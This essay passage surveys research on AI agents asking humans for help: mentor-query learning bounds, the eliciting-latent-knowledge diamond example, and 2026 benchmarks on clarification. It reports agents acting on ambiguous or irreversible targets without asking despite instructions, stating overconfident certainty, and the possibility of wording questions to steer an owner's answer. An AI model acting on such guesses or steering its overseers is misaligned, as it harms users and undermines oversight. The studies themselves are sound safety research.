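Most learning theory allows an agent to make mistakes as long as their average rate falls. This doesn't help if a single mistake is irreparable. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can, at any step, ask a mentor to show what they would do.

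Plaut and colleagues proved that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor at a steady rate or, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They also give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were recoverable. As the number of steps grows, the algorithm's rate of asking and its extra risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor both approach zero.

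The result also assumes "local generalisation", which means that advice for one situation works almost as well in a similar one. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′),

for some constant L. The agent can therefore reuse old advice in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones.

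*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that also have to earn rewards where some actions can't be undone. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer, but this can be extremely slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step then takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10.

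The assumptions are harder to satisfy when an agent's world model has changed. The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they allow it to dig out the wrong hedge if the mentor would have done the same. Small differences can also change what a name refers to. In the example of the two crossing holes, a stored name no longer fit any edge after a tiny increase in one radius. And a new model may describe situations by different features, so that the agent has to work out again which situations are similar.

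### Readings that differ only where nobody can check

Sometimes an agent can find two readings that disagree, but the person can't tell which is right. The standard example comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Its developers train a "reporter", which reads the AI's internal state and answers "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers only for cases people can judge.

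At least two reporters could fit all those answers. One reports whether the diamond is present according to the AI's model, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the agent asked a person about this case, the person would see a diamond and answer "yes", and the agent would then eliminate the reporter that had correctly answered "no".

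The developers could easily answer if asked instead whether they care about the diamond or the video. But they would still have to find out which reporter is which, because the two sets of network weights aren't labeled that way.

Suppose two situations are consistent with exactly the same examples, but the correct answer about some new case is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A method that has only the examples must treat both situations alike, so if it answers, it will be wrong in one of them. A method that guarantees never to be wrong must therefore leave the case open. A learner can still learn to tell cats from dogs by assuming that people usually mean simple or natural concepts, but this assumption only makes its answers likely to be right and doesn't guarantee it.

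A related argument concerns automated ontology identification, which would find human concepts inside an AI's model without further human help. Suppose this method always produces reporters that never wrongly answer "yes" and that correctly answer "yes" in at least one case people can't judge. Its users could add those cases to the examples and run it again. If it never got stuck, they might eventually have correct answers for every case, including those that would force people to revise their concepts.

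How people should revise a concept depends on what they care about. A diamond replaced by its mirror image is as good as before, but a mirror-image dog might look healthy and then starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A method seems unlikely to learn this difference from factual questions about a few easy cases.

This makes such a method look implausible, but doesn't prove it impossible. Each round could add only trivial cases, such as documents with one more blank space at the end, so even endless rounds might not get very far. With a slightly weaker guarantee, errors would also build up. If each new answer had an independent 0.1% chance of error, 1,000 answers would all be right only 37% of the time. It is more useful to let the reporter answer "unclear". The agent can then look for a plan that leaves the diamond clearly in the vault, and nobody has to decide the strange cases.

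### Whether today's agents ask

Several 2026 experiments tested whether language-model agents ask when an instruction is unclear. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two. The agents were explicitly told to ask if a request was ambiguous, but they changed something without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, with rates from 20.0% to 62.2% across 11 models. This happened in 10.6% of runs when the items were largely isolated and 76.1% when they belonged to a larger structure, such as an email thread or a recurring series of meetings.

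An agent can appear competent when it has chosen the right item by luck. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents ended up with the right item on a website. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. The agent had received a clarifying answer in only three.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied how clearly an instruction identified its target in software maintenance tasks such as deleting an old branch of a project. When the instruction named the exact object, the agent affected a wrong one in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects, the figure was 75.1%. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the stakes made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0%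 when it would spread through a shared system and be irreversible. In the hedge example's terms, they responded to the probability of reading B but hardly to the −100. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because an unclear target gives the agent something specific to ask about, which danger alone doesn't.

Agents also miss ambiguities. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person described puzzle pieces to an AI that had to pick them out. Adding similar pieces raised the AI's error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed its stated uncertainty. The models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. The probabilities they assigned to their choices were even less reliable, averaging 97% when only 53% of the choices were right.

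A missing rule is especially hard to notice, because nothing in the instruction suggests a second reading. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) on different versions of 48 tasks. When a rule was left out, agents completed about as many tasks as with full instructions, but complied with all the task's rules in only 4.7% of runs. How often agents asked also depended on the harness, averaging 26.6% of underspecified runs in one and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

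Clarification also has to come early enough to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points during their work. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the rate of succeeding at least once in three attempts was 78% when the clarification came after 10% of the work and 50% when it came after 30%. After 70%, it no longer helped. When three models could choose for themselves whether and when to ask, they asked in 52%, 23% and 0% of sessions, and the two that asked did so about halfway through on average.

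But an agent may not discover what is unclear until it has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with three to five gaps, most of which become apparent during the work. On database tasks, one model asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the instructions. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent should first explore in ways it can undo, then ask before it commits to a plan.

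On *HiL-Bench*, models solved 75% to 89% of tasks with full information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide when to ask. Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions, and it got better at asking and solved more tasks, even in a domain it hadn't trained on. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

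### How asking goes wrong

These experiments may make asking look more reliable than it would be after a change of world model, because the missing answer usually existed. *HiL-Bench*, for instance, included only gaps with a single correct resolution. An owner who has never heard of isotopes has no opinion about carbon-14, and Lequette objected that even the designer may not know which new edge corresponds to an old one. The owner can still decide, but the decision is a new instruction, not evidence of what they originally meant. If the owner doesn't want to decide, the agent needs a cautious fallback plan.

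Questions can also be hard to understand. A robot that now models the garden as millions of coloured points shouldn't ask its owner whether point 48,211 belongs to the hedge. It would do better to show the owner how the garden would look after each possible action. Current agents' questions have simpler problems with wording. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) used a language model to classify faults in agents' questions. The most common was poor question quality, mainly because agents combined several questions into one.

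The way an agent describes its choice can change the reply it gets. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle task and asked whether the AI had picked the right piece. With the AI's usual brief message, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices and couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. When the AI described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on exactly the turns where it was wrong, they accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add doubt. When they relied on the AI's own uncertainty instead, expressing doubt could do more harm than good.

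An agent might also learn to steer the reply on purpose. For example, a robot biased towards easy interpretations of its goal could word its question so that the owner picks one bush instead of eleven. According to Arbital, designers should show that an agent has no incentive to influence how people identify its goal. They could remove that incentive by having the agent treat what the owner originally meant as a fact about the past, which no question can change.

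Even clear, neutral questions become a burden if there are too many. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, but people who nearly always click "yes" may stop reading, just as CAD users grew tired of programs that suspended the rebuild at every error. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found that as the number of possible readings grew, agents made more wrong assumptions and tended to repeat questions. Agents can learn to be more selective. When Pu and colleagues told an agent that the user was very busy, it asked fewer than half as many questions as when they told it the user was sitting nearby and waiting to help, but kept only about two thirds of the benefit.

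Finally, the agent has to know whom to ask. Arbital points out that "programmer" is itself a term in the agent's model, so a change of model can make it lose its referent too. An agent that defined its programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms could not find them after learning quantum physics. Defining them as whoever types at a certain keyboard would survive the change, but anyone who took over the keyboard would count as a programmer. Arbital also mentions identifying them as the agents who caused the AI's code to exist, which requires a model that represents causes. As a simple precaution, the agent can keep the old model running until the programmers have answered the questions the new one raises, since it can still find them in the old model.
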